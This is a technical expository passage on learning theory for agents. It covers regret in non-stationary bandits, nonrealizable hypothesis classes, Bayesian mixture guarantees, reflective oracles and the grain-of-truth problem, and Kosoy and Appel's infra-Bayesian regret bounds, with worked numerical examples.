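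Regret in an MDP is a kind of policy regret, because the benchmark policy produces its own sequence of states. If an environment reacts to the last m actions by a fixed rule, the agent can treat those actions as the state of an MDP and use UCRL2. It then competes with every policy instead of only fixed actions. But with K actions, the MDP has Kᵐ states, which is 1,024 for two actions and a memory of ten. The bound from repeating actions grows only linearly with m and holds even if the rule changes over time.

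### Change as one more unknown

A Bayesian designer can put a prior on how the environment changes as well as on what it is like now. The agent then faces one larger POMDP with fixed rules, as it does when the rules of a POMDP are unknown. Here the hidden state includes the current rewards. The agent doesn't need a separate mechanism for forgetting, because Bayes' rule gives old observations less influence when the prior makes change likely.

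This doesn't make every changing bandit stationary. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) calls a bandit stationary if the probabilities of the rewards from any list of actions are the same no matter at which steps the agent takes them. In the paper's main example, one arm pays 1 with a known probability of 0.8. The other arm always pays 1 in its good state and 0 in its bad state. Before each step, with probability q, a fair coin flip resets that arm's state.

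If q is 0, the second arm never changes, so the bandit is stationary. If q is 1, the arm's state often changes, but to the agent it is the same as an arm that gives a reward half the time, so the bandit is still stationary. For any q in between, the bandit is non-stationary, because rewards from neighbouring steps resemble each other more than rewards from distant steps.

The example also shows a weakness of dynamic regret. A benchmark that always picks the better arm for the second arm's current state earns an average of 0.9 per step for every q. When q is 1, no agent can average more than 0.8, so even an optimal agent has dynamic regret of 0.1T. The opposite problem arises if the benchmark is the single arm with the best long-run average, which earns 0.8. When q is just above 0, a good agent averages nearly 0.9 by staying with the second arm while it is the better arm, so its regret is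 about −0.1T.

The variation budget V has a similar weakness. When q is 1, V is about T/2 if we describe the second arm as switching between two states and 0 if we describe it as a fair coin, even though the agent's experience is the same under both descriptions. Kosoy's random password was ambiguous in the same way.

An agent with a prior over changes can also work out when information isn't worth having. In *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022), Liu, Kuang and Van Roy describe a choice between two coins that pay $1 for heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails. At each step, there is a 99% chance that someone replaces it with a new coin chosen the same way. One toss reveals which kind the second coin is, but it will probably be replaced by the next step. The best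 policy always tosses the first coin and earns 99 cents per step on average. Thompson sampling tosses the second coin at least 49.5% of the time and earns at most 75 cents per step on average.

Their alternative, predictive sampling, draws a possible sequence of future rewards and calculates each action's expected immediate payoff as if that sequence were the true future. Future tosses of the second coin give almost no information about its current toss, so the estimate for that coin stays near 50 cents and the agent keeps tossing the first. In a stationary bandit, the future rewards reveal each arm's true average, and the method is equivalent to Thompson sampling.

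Bayesian regret bounds also extend to bandits that change over time. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* replaces the entropy of the best action in Russo and Van Roy's bound with its entropy rate h, the average amount of new uncertainty about the best action at each step. If Γ̄ is the largest information ratio, Thompson sampling loses at most about √(Γ̄h) per step in the long run. If there are two arms and the better one changes at random once every 2,000 steps on average, h is about 0.0043 nats, and with Γ̄ = 1 the bound is about 0.066 per step. The bound doesn't shrink as the run gets longer, because the better arm keeps changing.

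Only changes in the best action matter for this bound. The analysis includes a simulated test of two versions of a web page, whose performance rose and fell together quickly while the difference between them changed slowly. Which version was better changed only five times in 1,000 periods. The speed of the shared changes had almost no effect on the algorithms' regret, but a variation budget would have counted all of those changes.

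These results assume that the agent knows the probabilities governing the changes and that its actions don't affect them. A company that has run thousands of similar tests may be able to estimate those probabilities. A prior over how other agents will react is harder to justify, especially if they are also modelling the agent.

The bounds also hold only on average over possible sequences of changes. Dividing them by the prior weight of the true sequence doesn't give a useful frequentist guarantee, because that weight keeps shrinking as the run gets longer. In the two-arm example, any particular sequence with five changes in 10,000 steps has a prior probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

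But the division does work for the laws of change themselves. Suppose the agent doesn't know q, and its prior gives positive weight to each value on a list that includes the true one. Each value of q then counts as one environment, whose weight stays fixed. The agent's actions can't affect the changes, so there are no traps and the class is learnable. By the theorem for countable classes, a Bayes-optimal agent's average regret goes to zero for every q on the list. This regret is measured against a policy that is given q but still has to detect each change.

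## What happens when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses?

An agent that doesn't know how quickly a bandit changes can learn the rate if its prior gives the true value positive weight. Most of the guarantees so far need a condition of this kind. An environment is realizable if it is in the agent's hypothesis class, and nonrealizable if it isn't. A frequentist bound covers only the members of the class, so it doesn't limit regret in a nonrealizable environment. A Bayesian bound doesn't either, because we would have to divide by the prior weight of the true environment, which is zero.

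### Why the class usually leaves out the truth

An agent has to compute with its hypotheses on a computer that is only a small part of the world, so it can't run an exact simulation of a world that contains that computer and much else. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this problem irreflexivity. The obstacle is also logical, because if a hypothesis perfectly predicted the agent's own actions, the agent could look up the prediction and do the opposite. The problem therefore affects any agent that models its own hardware, considers rewriting its own code, or deals with others who are modelling it. Even AIXI, with unlimited computing power, has no hypothesis for a world that contains another AIXI.

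A commenter on that post objected that an agent can sometimes learn about things it can't simulate. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are NP-hard to compute, but the agent can find out which one the function returns by asking about a network of 100 points that are all connected. The answer will be 100 in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone replying accepted the example but called such cases contrived. It is hard to imagine a class of hypotheses that designers can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of our universe.

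An agent can eventually predict as well as the best hypothesis in its class even if none of those hypotheses is true. Suppose an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and starts with a uniform prior over that bias. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, its forecast converges to 1/2, the best forecast that any fixed bias can give.

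But suppose the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. After 31 flips there have been 21 heads, so the agent gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next 32 flips are all tails. By the end of that block it favours tails, and the next 64 flips are all heads. An agent that bets on the likelier side loses about the first third of every block, however long it plays. Someone who always bet on a repeat of the last flip would lose once per block, or about 20 times in a million flips.

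### Low regret inside the class, failure outside it

We might hope that an algorithm that learns a broad class will also do reasonably well just outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a counterexample. The agent chooses between a good action, which always pays 1, and a bad action, which always pays 0. It also sees a red or blue light at every step, which has no effect on its reward. The hypothesis class contains only bandits, so the colour probabilities depend only on the current action. Consider this policy:

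- Play the bad action for as long as the lights have gone red, blue, red, blue and so on without exception.
- After the first exception, play the good action forever.

If the light is a fair coin flip, the pattern continues at each step with probability 1/2, so the agent plays the bad action 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times on average. This average is at most about 2.2 in any bandit. The policy's regret is thus bounded by a small constant across the whole class, far better than the √(KT) that good bandit algorithms guarantee. But if the lights alternate, the agent plays the bad action forever and its regret is T.

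The agent could still do badly if the pattern were slightly noisy, because the policy can tolerate exceptions. For example, it could keep playing the bad action while fewer than 10% of neighbouring lights match. A fair coin meets this condition over 100 flips with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so regret in the class would still be small.

A larger class doesn't solve the problem either. A two-state POMDP can produce alternating lights, so an agent that learns every finite connected POMDP can't have this particular flaw. But it can have the same flaw when the light is red exactly at steps whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1). Every finite POMDP gives a long run of this sequence a vanishingly small probability, even though a short program can print it.

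The post concedes that the example feels contrived, since it isn't clear why training would produce an agent with such a flaw. But a regret bound doesn't rule out the flaw. The danger also extends beyond rare coincidences, because a regular pattern can be common in the real world and still almost impossible under every hypothesis in the class.

### False promises

A Bayes-optimal agent can't have this flaw if at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability and the agent knows that its actions don't affect its observations. Swapping a bad action for a better one would then always raise its expected reward. This argument fails if some hypotheses allow actions to affect later observations.

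*Performance guarantees* uses an example about Morse code messages to show how that can go wrong. In a version with numbers, the agent chooses at each step between working, which adds 0.2 to its reward, and idling, which adds nothing. A green light would add 0.8, but the light is always red, so the agent should always work. At step 100, a message in the agent's observations promises that if it idles until step 200, the light will then be green for 100 steps. The agent idles, but the light stays red. A new message makes the same offer for steps 200 to 400, then another for steps 400 to 800, and so on.

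Suppose that, among the hypotheses with such messages, the prior gives weight 1/2 to the first promise being true, 1/4 to the second being the first true one, 1/8 to the third, and so on. After each broken promise, the agent gives the next one a probability of 1/2. (Hypotheses without promises make these messages so unlikely that the agent soon rules them out.) A promise made at step t costs 0.2 per step for t steps and offers 0.8 per step for the t steps after that. The agent therefore accepts it if

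0.5 × 0.8 × γᵗ > 0.2, which is the same as γᵗ > 1/2.

With γ = 0.9999, the agent accepts any promise made before about step 6,930. It accepts seven and idles from step 100 to step 12,800, losing about 71% of the discounted reward it could have earned. Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't help, because a more patient agent accepts promises for longer. The loss always ends up between about 50% and 75%.

This example has no traps because, under each hypothesis, idling has effects for only a limited time. The class is learnable, and Bayes-optimal policies learn it. They fail in the true environment, where every promise is false, because that environment is not in the class.

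The example depends heavily on the prior. A hypothesis that rewards the agent for ignoring the message takes about as many bits to describe as one that rewards it for obeying. If the prior gave both the same weight, the messages would give the agent no reason to idle. A simplicity-weighted prior might therefore protect the agent, but nobody has proved this, and the possibility of large rewards far in the future makes the question hard. The example rules out a guarantee that holds for every prior, but it is much weaker evidence about sensible priors.

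### What mixtures of predictors guarantee

Prediction is more forgiving than action. Suppose an agent predicts a sequence by averaging its hypotheses, weighted by a prior that it updates by Bayes' rule. Score each prediction by −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so that a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits. The mixture always gives the observed data at least w times the probability that a hypothesis with prior weight w gives them. It follows that, on any data whatever,

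loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the hypothesis + log₂(1/w).

The mixture's total log loss over the agent's entire life therefore exceeds that of a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million by at most about 20 bits, even if every hypothesis is false. The agent that believed the promises easily satisfies this bound. It gave each promise a probability of 1/2, so seven broken promises added only about seven bits to its log loss, but it lost most of its reward because of them.

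Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, proved how far this goes for larger classes. If the truth is in the class, some Bayesian mixture is nearly as good as any predictor you care to name. Over n steps its expected loss is higher by at most about 8 log₂ n bits, plus smaller terms, whichever member of the class is true. For a million steps the main term is about 160 bits. The class can be uncountable and needs no structure, and the prior needs to give weight to only countably many members. (The theorem shows that such a prior exists, but finding it is a separate problem.)

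If the true environment may lie outside an uncountable class of hypotheses, every Bayesian mixture can fail. In Ryabko's example, the data are a sequence of 0s and 1s in which, say, 11% of the symbols are 1s. Each such sequence has its own hypothesis, which predicts a 1 with probability 11% as long as the data match that sequence and, after the first mismatch, predicts the symbol 2 forever. The hypothesis for the actual sequence loses about 0.5 bits per step.

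A mixture loses those 0.5 bits too, and on average it loses another 0.5 bits per step in identifying which hypothesis to follow, because each new symbol rules out more hypotheses. Its total loss of 1 bit per step is no better than giving 0 and 1 equal probability. A predictor that ignores the class and always gives 1 a probability of 11% loses only 0.5 bits per step.

Ryabko concludes that it is better to enlarge the class until it contains the truth, even if the predictor's average loss then never goes to zero. A designer can do this by modelling the parts of the world that make sense and allowing the rest to be any sequence.

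### A pattern inside noise

Solomonoff's prior covers every computable sequence, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) treats eventual success on all of them as a natural meaning of "universal" prediction. If every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, but the odd bits follow no computable rule, the sequence as a whole isn't computable. The usual theorem then doesn't apply, even though a child would quickly learn to predict the even bits.

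The bound for mixtures isn't enough to prove that Solomonoff's method also learns to predict the even bits, because it limits only the total loss. In principle, the predictor could keep making mistakes on even bits and offset them by doing well on odd bits.

Hutter asked in 2004 whether Solomonoff's method can learn to predict some bits of a sequence when the others may follow no computable rule. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) showed that it can. Suppose a computable rule predicts some of the bits, makes no prediction for the others, and is never wrong. If it makes infinitely many predictions, the probability that Solomonoff's method gives to the correct bit at those positions goes to 1. One application is labeling images of letters, where the labels follow a rule but there may be no computable rule for which image comes next.

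The result holds only for a normalised version of the method, which rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to 1. The original version also assigns some probability to the sequence ending, because some of the programs in Solomonoff's mixture stop printing. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence with repeated bits on which that probability stays substantial at infinitely many even positions, so the original version's probability for the correct bit doesn't converge to 1. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it covers passive prediction, where the forecasts don't affect the data.

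Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens if the pattern is random. Suppose each even bit is 1 with probability 90%, independently of everything else. It isn't known whether the forecasts for the even bits converge to 90% regardless of the odd bits. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved that they do for a variant of Solomonoff's method, but noted that this doesn't settle the question for the ordinary method.

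In Kusum's variant, the hypotheses can use the predictor's own forecasts. (This requires a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which we will come to shortly.) One hypothesis therefore copies the predictor on the odd bits and forecasts 90% on the even bits. The two have exactly the same loss on the odd bits, so those cancel, and the bound for mixtures limits the difference on the even bits alone. If the rule takes K bits to describe, the expected number of forecasts that are off by more than ε is at most

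(K + C) · ln 2 / (2ε²),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If K + C is 100, the forecasts are off by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average. Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, computable or not. If it keeps giving probabilities close to 70%, then in the long run about 70% of those bits are 1s.

### Agnostic regret bounds

For agents that act, a theorem that allows the truth to lie outside the class usually takes the form

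Regret ≤ (the usual bound) + c · ε · T.

Here ε is the distance from the true environment to the nearest member of the class, and c depends on the problem. Such bounds are called agnostic. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the theory of nonrealizable learning as rich for prediction but much less developed for reinforcement learning. It cites work by Zanette and colleagues among the existing results for reinforcement learning.

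The extra term comes from errors in the nearest hypothesis. Suppose episodes last H steps, and this hypothesis gets the probabilities of the next state and reward wrong by at most ε at each step, whatever the agent does. An error at one step can affect the rest of the episode, so a policy's expected reward per episode under the hypothesis can differ from its true value by up to about εH²/2. An agent that acts optimally for the hypothesis can therefore fall short of the best policy by about εH² per episode, or εHT over T steps.

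With episodes of 100 steps and an error of 0.1% per step, the bound on the loss is 0.1 per step out of a maximum of 1. With an error of 1% per step, the bound is trivial. Losses of this order can occur. For example, if one way of running a machine carries an unmodelled 0.1% risk per step of breaking it for the rest of the episode, an agent that runs it that way loses about 5% of its reward compared with one that runs it safely.

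More data doesn't reduce this term. If the usual bound is 10√T and the extra term is 0.01T, the extra term is larger after a million steps, and average regret may never fall below 0.01. If the class is far from the truth, the bound allows the agent to lose nearly everything. Alternating lights are 1/2 away from the nearest bandit, so even with c = 1 an agnostic bound would permit an average loss of 0.5 per step forever. A small agent in a complicated world should expect distances this large unless it measures distance only in the respects that matter for its decisions.

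### Other agents

Other agents are the hardest case because they can respond to the agent's own reasoning. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism* gives an example with a bettor called Bob and a very good predictor called Omega. Omega asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, and for both questions Bob gives each answer a probability of 1/2. He wins $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses $1 otherwise, so he expects to gain 5 cents.

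But Omega can predict Bob's answers and knows the true ones, so it picks a question that Bob will get wrong if there is one. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. To predict this loss, he would need a hypothesis in which Omega's choice of question depends on how he will answer.

Suppose Alice and Bob are both Bayesian agents, each trying to predict the other. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. Each agent's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the other's actual policy. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over that same class. Widening the class doesn't automatically solve the problem, because the Bayes-optimal policies become more complicated too.

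Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a solution in 2016 using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", including when the program itself consults the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

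The oracle's random answers avoid the paradox of a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2, with the oracle answering yes or no with equal probability.

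With a reflective oracle, a Bayes-optimal agent is a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the class it reasons about. Alice and Bob can then each have the other among their hypotheses. But no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, so this shows that mutual prediction is consistent, not how a real agent could do it.

Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles and that the solution works only if all the agents use the same one. Suppose Alice and Bob drive towards each other, and each queries an oracle about which side the other will choose, then picks the matching side. An oracle that returns "left" for both is consistent, and so is one that returns "right" for both. If Alice uses the first and Bob uses the second, she drives on the left, he drives on the right, and they crash. Over many meetings Alice might learn a habit as simple as Bob's, but in general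 his policy needn't be in her hypothesis class. Kosoy concludes that the agents' designers would in effect have to coordinate in advance. This seems a serious limitation, since an agent most needs guarantees when it meets agents whose designers didn't coordinate with its own.

Meulemans and colleagues assumed a grain of truth in their equilibrium result for agents that predict their own actions. To satisfy this assumption, they use reflective oracles to build a class that covers every computable universe, including the agent inside it. They prove that agents with a simplicity-weighted prior over this class can predict each other consistently.

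These agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose an agent in the cooperate-or-defect game from the previous section assigns 80% probability to its partner making the same choice as it does. It then expects 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 from cooperating and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 from defecting, so it cooperates, even though defecting would be better if its partner's choice were fixed. The simplicity-weighted prior makes such reasoning more likely, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The construction builds on reflective oracles, so Kosoy's objection appears to apply to it too.

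## Can an agent be given guarantees from a partial description of its environment?

An agent can have true hypotheses about parts of the world, even though none of its hypotheses can describe the whole world. For example, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* describes a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects will move, but not what people will do. A description of only the objects could be true. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, aims to provide regret bounds for agents with such partial hypotheses.

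### Regret against a constraint

An ordinary hypothesis about a bandit gives one probability distribution over outcomes for each action. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis M instead gives a closed convex set of distributions M(a), called an imprecise belief, for each action a. M is true if the real distribution always lies in this set, even if it changes at every step and depends on everything the agent has done. Several hypotheses can therefore be true at once, some more precise than others.

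Let f(M, a) be the lowest expected reward from action a under any distribution in M(a). The regret of policy π is then

Regret(π, M, T) = T · (max over a of f(M, a)) − (the lowest expected total reward of π in any environment where M is true).

The benchmark, often called the maximin value, is the most an agent could be sure of earning if it knew M and nothing else. The regret is called maximin regret. If every set contains just one distribution, maximin regret is ordinary bandit regret. The sets are convex because a mixture of distributions is never worse than the worst one in it, so adding mixtures doesn't change f.

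Suppose that under M, arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and arm B does so with probability 0.5. The worst-case expected reward is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so the benchmark is 0.5 per step and an agent that always pulls B has no regret. This is still true if A's probability is in fact 0.9 at every step, although by the ordinary standard the agent then loses 0.4 per step.

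The class could also contain a second hypothesis, that A pays with probability at least 0.85. If A really pays with probability 0.9, both hypotheses are true, and the second has a benchmark of 0.85. An agent with sublinear regret against both must get an average reward of at least about 0.85 in the long run. In general, the agent is guaranteed about as much as the highest benchmark of any true hypothesis in its class, even if no hypothesis in the class describes the environment completely.

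This guarantee is frequentist because it holds for each hypothesis separately. A designer can also put a prior on the hypotheses and average the regret over them. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that the theorem for countable classes still holds, with the same proof, so policies that minimise this average regret learn every learnable countable class.

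*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses the Ellsberg paradox to explain why someone might use a set of distributions instead of averaging over them. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet that pays $100 on either colour more highly if the ball comes from the first urn. No prior explains this, because under any prior the expected values of the two bets on each urn add up to $100. But if someone believes only that the second urn is between 40% and 60% red, and values bets by their worst-case expected value, each bet on that urn is worth $40.

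The example shows that people choose this way but doesn't prove that they should. It also shows why such an agent may want to randomise. If it flips a coin to decide which colour to bet on, it wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so the coin flip is worth $50.

### Learning which constraints hold

Learnability has the same definition as before, with maximin regret in place of ordinary regret. *Performance guarantees* states that every class of these hypotheses about bandits with finitely many arms is learnable, and proves it for countable classes. The argument treats the unknown part of the environment as an opponent who knows the agent's policy and may choose any distribution that the true hypothesis allows:

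1. The agent pulls the arm with the best average so far. It also explores the other arms, at a rate that falls towards zero but never reaches it.
2. Let v be the benchmark of a true hypothesis, and let a\* be the arm that achieves it. The opponent can't push the expected reward of a\* below v, so over many pulls its average is almost certain to be at least about v.
3. Whenever the agent isn't exploring, it pulls an arm whose average is at least as high as that of a\*. If the arm's average drops below that, the agent switches. Its overall average therefore ends up at v or higher.

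In the example with arms A and B, the opponent might set A's reward to 0.9 for 1,000 pulls and then cut it to 0.4. The agent keeps pulling A for about another 4,000 steps, until A's average reward falls to 0.5. Over the 5,000 pulls, the agent has still earned about 2,500, or 0.5 per pull. The opponent can lure the agent into bad pulls only by first giving it enough extra reward to offset them.

Kosoy also proved a version for POMDPs with finitely many states, where each hypothesis gives a set of allowed distributions for the next state. The result requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever the opponent does within the constraint. Traps are as much of a problem as before. An ordinary environment is a special case of a constraint, so the class with two doors is still not learnable.

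Partial hypotheses give some protection against the failures described earlier, such as an agent that behaves badly when lights are red exactly at square-free steps. Suppose the agent has to guess each colour and has no hypothesis that describes the whole sequence, but has one in which every fourth light is blue and the rest are unspecified. That hypothesis is true, and an agent that knew it could be sure of getting a quarter of its guesses right. An agent with low regret must therefore also get at least about a quarter right. If the hypothesis also specifies that every ninth light is blue, the guaranteed share rises to a third.

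The bound doesn't say which guesses will be right. The agent might miss every fourth light and make up for it elsewhere.

### Bandits with infinitely many arms

When there are only a few arms, the adversarial bandit algorithm Exp3 gives a bound without the new theory. Exp3 competes with the best single arm, which on average earns at least its worst-case expected reward. For two arms and a million steps, its maximin regret is therefore at most about 3,060, or 0.003 per step. Exp3 uses no hypotheses, and it will learn that A yields 0.9 if A keeps doing so.

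Kosoy therefore concentrates on problems with infinitely many arms. In one example, a city sets the lengths of its red and green lights each day. Two roads lead out of a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The average number of leisure trips is fixed but unknown. The split between the beach and the cinema can depend on the weather, the films and the lights.

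Theory for bandits with fixed odds doesn't apply here because the division of drivers between the roads keeps changing. The usual theory for adversarial bandits doesn't apply either, because drivers might suddenly switch roads when a light exceeds some length, so similar timings can have very different results. But the total number of trips still constrains the outcome. In the worst case, everyone takes the road with the longer wait, so a good cautious policy is to use the same timings at both junctions.

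Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, extends upper confidence bounds to such problems. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data, finds the one with the highest benchmark, and pulls that hypothesis's best arm. It repeats the same arm until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set substantially, then chooses again. Over N rounds, its regret is of order

R · (1/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C,

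up to logarithms. The parameters are:

- D_Z, the dimension of the space of hypotheses.
- D_W, the number of independent linear equations that a hypothesis imposes on the average outcome.
- C, the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.
- R, which measures how unevenly the equations are scaled and is similar to a condition number in linear algebra.
- S, the sine of the smallest angle between a constraint and the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. When S is small, a slight error about the constraint can greatly change which outcomes it allows.

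Kosoy proves that some dependence on D_Z, R and S is unavoidable, but the powers in the lower bounds don't match those in the upper bound. For ordinary linear bandits in D dimensions, the upper bound on regret gives D²√N, while the best possible rate is D√N. It isn't known whether the bound must depend on D_W.

Regret can also grow like log N if there is a suitable gap. One sufficient condition is that the best arm's worst case exceeds the best case of every inferior arm by a fixed amount. Arms A and B don't satisfy this condition, because A's best case of 0.9 is above 0.5.

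The bound covers only hypotheses that impose equations, such as a fixed total number of trips. This restriction is awkward because many things we know about the world are upper or lower limits rather than exact averages. Inequalities can be much harder. Kosoy shows that regret is at least of order N^((D−3)/(D−1)) in one family of problems with D-dimensional arms, where each hypothesis comes arbitrarily close to a single inequality. With 21 dimensions that is N^0.9, which is barely sublinear.

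### A coefficient for partial hypotheses

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, by Appel and Kosoy, extends the decision-estimation coefficient to hypotheses of this kind. An action can be a whole policy for an episode, so the theory covers episodic reinforcement learning as well as bandits. For a guess μ̄ and a distribution p over actions, the new coefficient is

dec_γ(μ̄) = min over p, max over M in H, of E[ f\*(M) − f(μ̄, a) − γ · D²(μ̄(a) → M(a)) ].

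Here f\*(M) is the benchmark for M, f(μ̄, a) is the reward the guess predicts for action a, and H is the hypothesis class. This differs from the ordinary coefficient in two ways:

- The distance runs from the guess to the nearest distribution that M allows. If the guess is that arm A pays 80% of the time, its distance from the hypothesis "between 40% and 90%" is zero. If the guess is 95%, the distance is that between 95% and 90%.
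- The reward comes from the guess, because M doesn't determine what the agent will actually earn.

For the regret bound, Appel and Kosoy choose the best γ for a given accuracy ε:

dec_ε(μ̄) = min over γ of ( max(dec_γ(μ̄), 0) + γε² ).

The coefficient is called fuzzy because it reduces the weight of a hypothesis gradually as the hypothesis gets further from the guess. An earlier version used a sharp cutoff, and attempts to prove a regret bound for hypotheses beyond the cutoff failed.

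With a new guess each round and a small failure probability δ, their version of Estimation-to-Decisions satisfies

Regret ≤ 2T · (largest dec_ε) + (total optimism) + 2Tδ, where ε² = (total inaccuracy)/T.

Inaccuracy is the squared distance from the guesses to a true hypothesis, summed over the rounds. Optimism is the total amount by which the guesses overestimate the reward. Optimism needs to be measured separately only for partial hypotheses, because with ordinary hypotheses accurate guesses can't be very optimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so its inaccuracy is zero, but it overestimates the reward by 0.1 in every round.

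### Guessing with a prediction market

Appel and Kosoy produce guesses with few errors of either kind by simulating a prediction market. There is one bettor for each hypothesis, and each starts with a share of a fixed total wealth. Each round works as follows:

1. The market sets a probability for every outcome of every action, choosing the odds so that total wealth will stay the same whatever happens.
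2. If these odds are outside what a hypothesis allows, its bettor bets on the nearest distribution that the hypothesis does allow.
3. A pessimist bets that the reward will be lower than the market predicts.
4. The agent acts, the bets pay out, and the new wealth determines how much influence each bettor has on the next odds.

(A further bettor, with very little money, only prevents division by zero.)

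If a hypothesis is true, its bettor makes money on average whenever the odds are far from what the hypothesis allows. The bettor for one of |H| hypotheses starts with a share of 1/(2|H|) and can never hold more than all the wealth, so the logarithm of its wealth can rise by at most ln(2|H|). This limits how often the market can be badly wrong, much as Xu and Zeevi's method limits how much an agent can lose to one action. The market also can't keep overestimating the reward, because the pessimist would then end up with more than all the wealth.

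With probability at least 1 − δ, total inaccuracy is at most ln(2|H|/δ), which is close to the bound for Bayesian updating with ordinary hypotheses. For a million hypotheses and δ = 0.001, this bound is about 21, regardless of the number of rounds. Total optimism grows like √T, where T is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds with the same δ, it is at most about 5,400, or an average of 0.005 per round.

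For an infinite class of hypotheses, the market uses a finite selection and widens each one slightly. A selected hypothesis that is close to the true one is normally slightly false, but widening it can make it exactly true, so imprecision makes the approximation easier to handle.

### Upper and lower bounds that don't match

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound on regret, which is well below the upper one. The gap depends on how fast the fuzzy coefficient shrinks as ε goes to zero. Without logarithms and the cost of estimation, the bounds are:

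| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

In the second row, for a million rounds, the best possible regret could be between about 1,000 and 32,000. A designer therefore often can't use the theory to predict how fast an agent will learn. The theory does show whether a single bound of order T^q, with q below 1, is possible for the whole class. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves such a bound. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the estimation errors grow slowly enough, the market-based algorithm achieves one.

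The theory also improves some bounds, including one for the linear problems in Kosoy's thesis, where the dependence on the hypothesis space's dimension D_Z falls from quadratic to linear.

The

 approach also applies to robust MDPs, where the hypothesis gives a set of allowed distributions for the reward and next state. Much of the earlier work assumes that the designer has a good simulation and that reality is close to it. Appel and Kosoy's agent instead learns directly from the real environment. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, its regret is of order H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound, by Yi Tian and colleagues, was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3).

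If we put both bounds on the same reward scale and ignore logarithms and constants, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A, or about 13 billion episodes with 20 states and 10 actions. Before then, its worse dependence on the number of states outweighs its better growth rate. Without the adjustment for scale, the threshold would be S⁷A/H⁶, or only about 18 episodes of 30 steps. That figure is misleading because the new bound essentially limits the total reward in an episode to 1, while the old one doesn't, which accounts for one of the old bound's factors of H.

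The proof relies on the agent needing to know little. Appel and Kosoy replace each robust MDP with a much vaguer hypothesis, which consists of a recommended action for each stage and state and a lower bound on a combination of the immediate reward and the value of the next state. It doesn't restrict the outcomes of other actions. If the original hypothesis is true, so is the vaguer one, and an agent with low regret against the vaguer one also has low regret against the original.

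However, their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. It is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T with a polynomial dependence on H, S and A. An efficient algorithm with such a bound exists for games where the agent sees the opponent's moves, but assuming the agent sees them is unnatural if the "opponent" stands for everything the agent can't model.

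### First experiments

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent's beliefs are a finite list of evaluators, each with a probability distribution and a constant. The agent scores a policy by its lowest value under any evaluator. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the update adds the reward from those histories to the constant. Without this addition, an observation could change which evaluator gives the worst case, and the agent would abandon a plan it had just judged best.

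The first experiment checked whether the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent when it has a single evaluator, as it should. The two agents' results were identical in four two-armed bandits.

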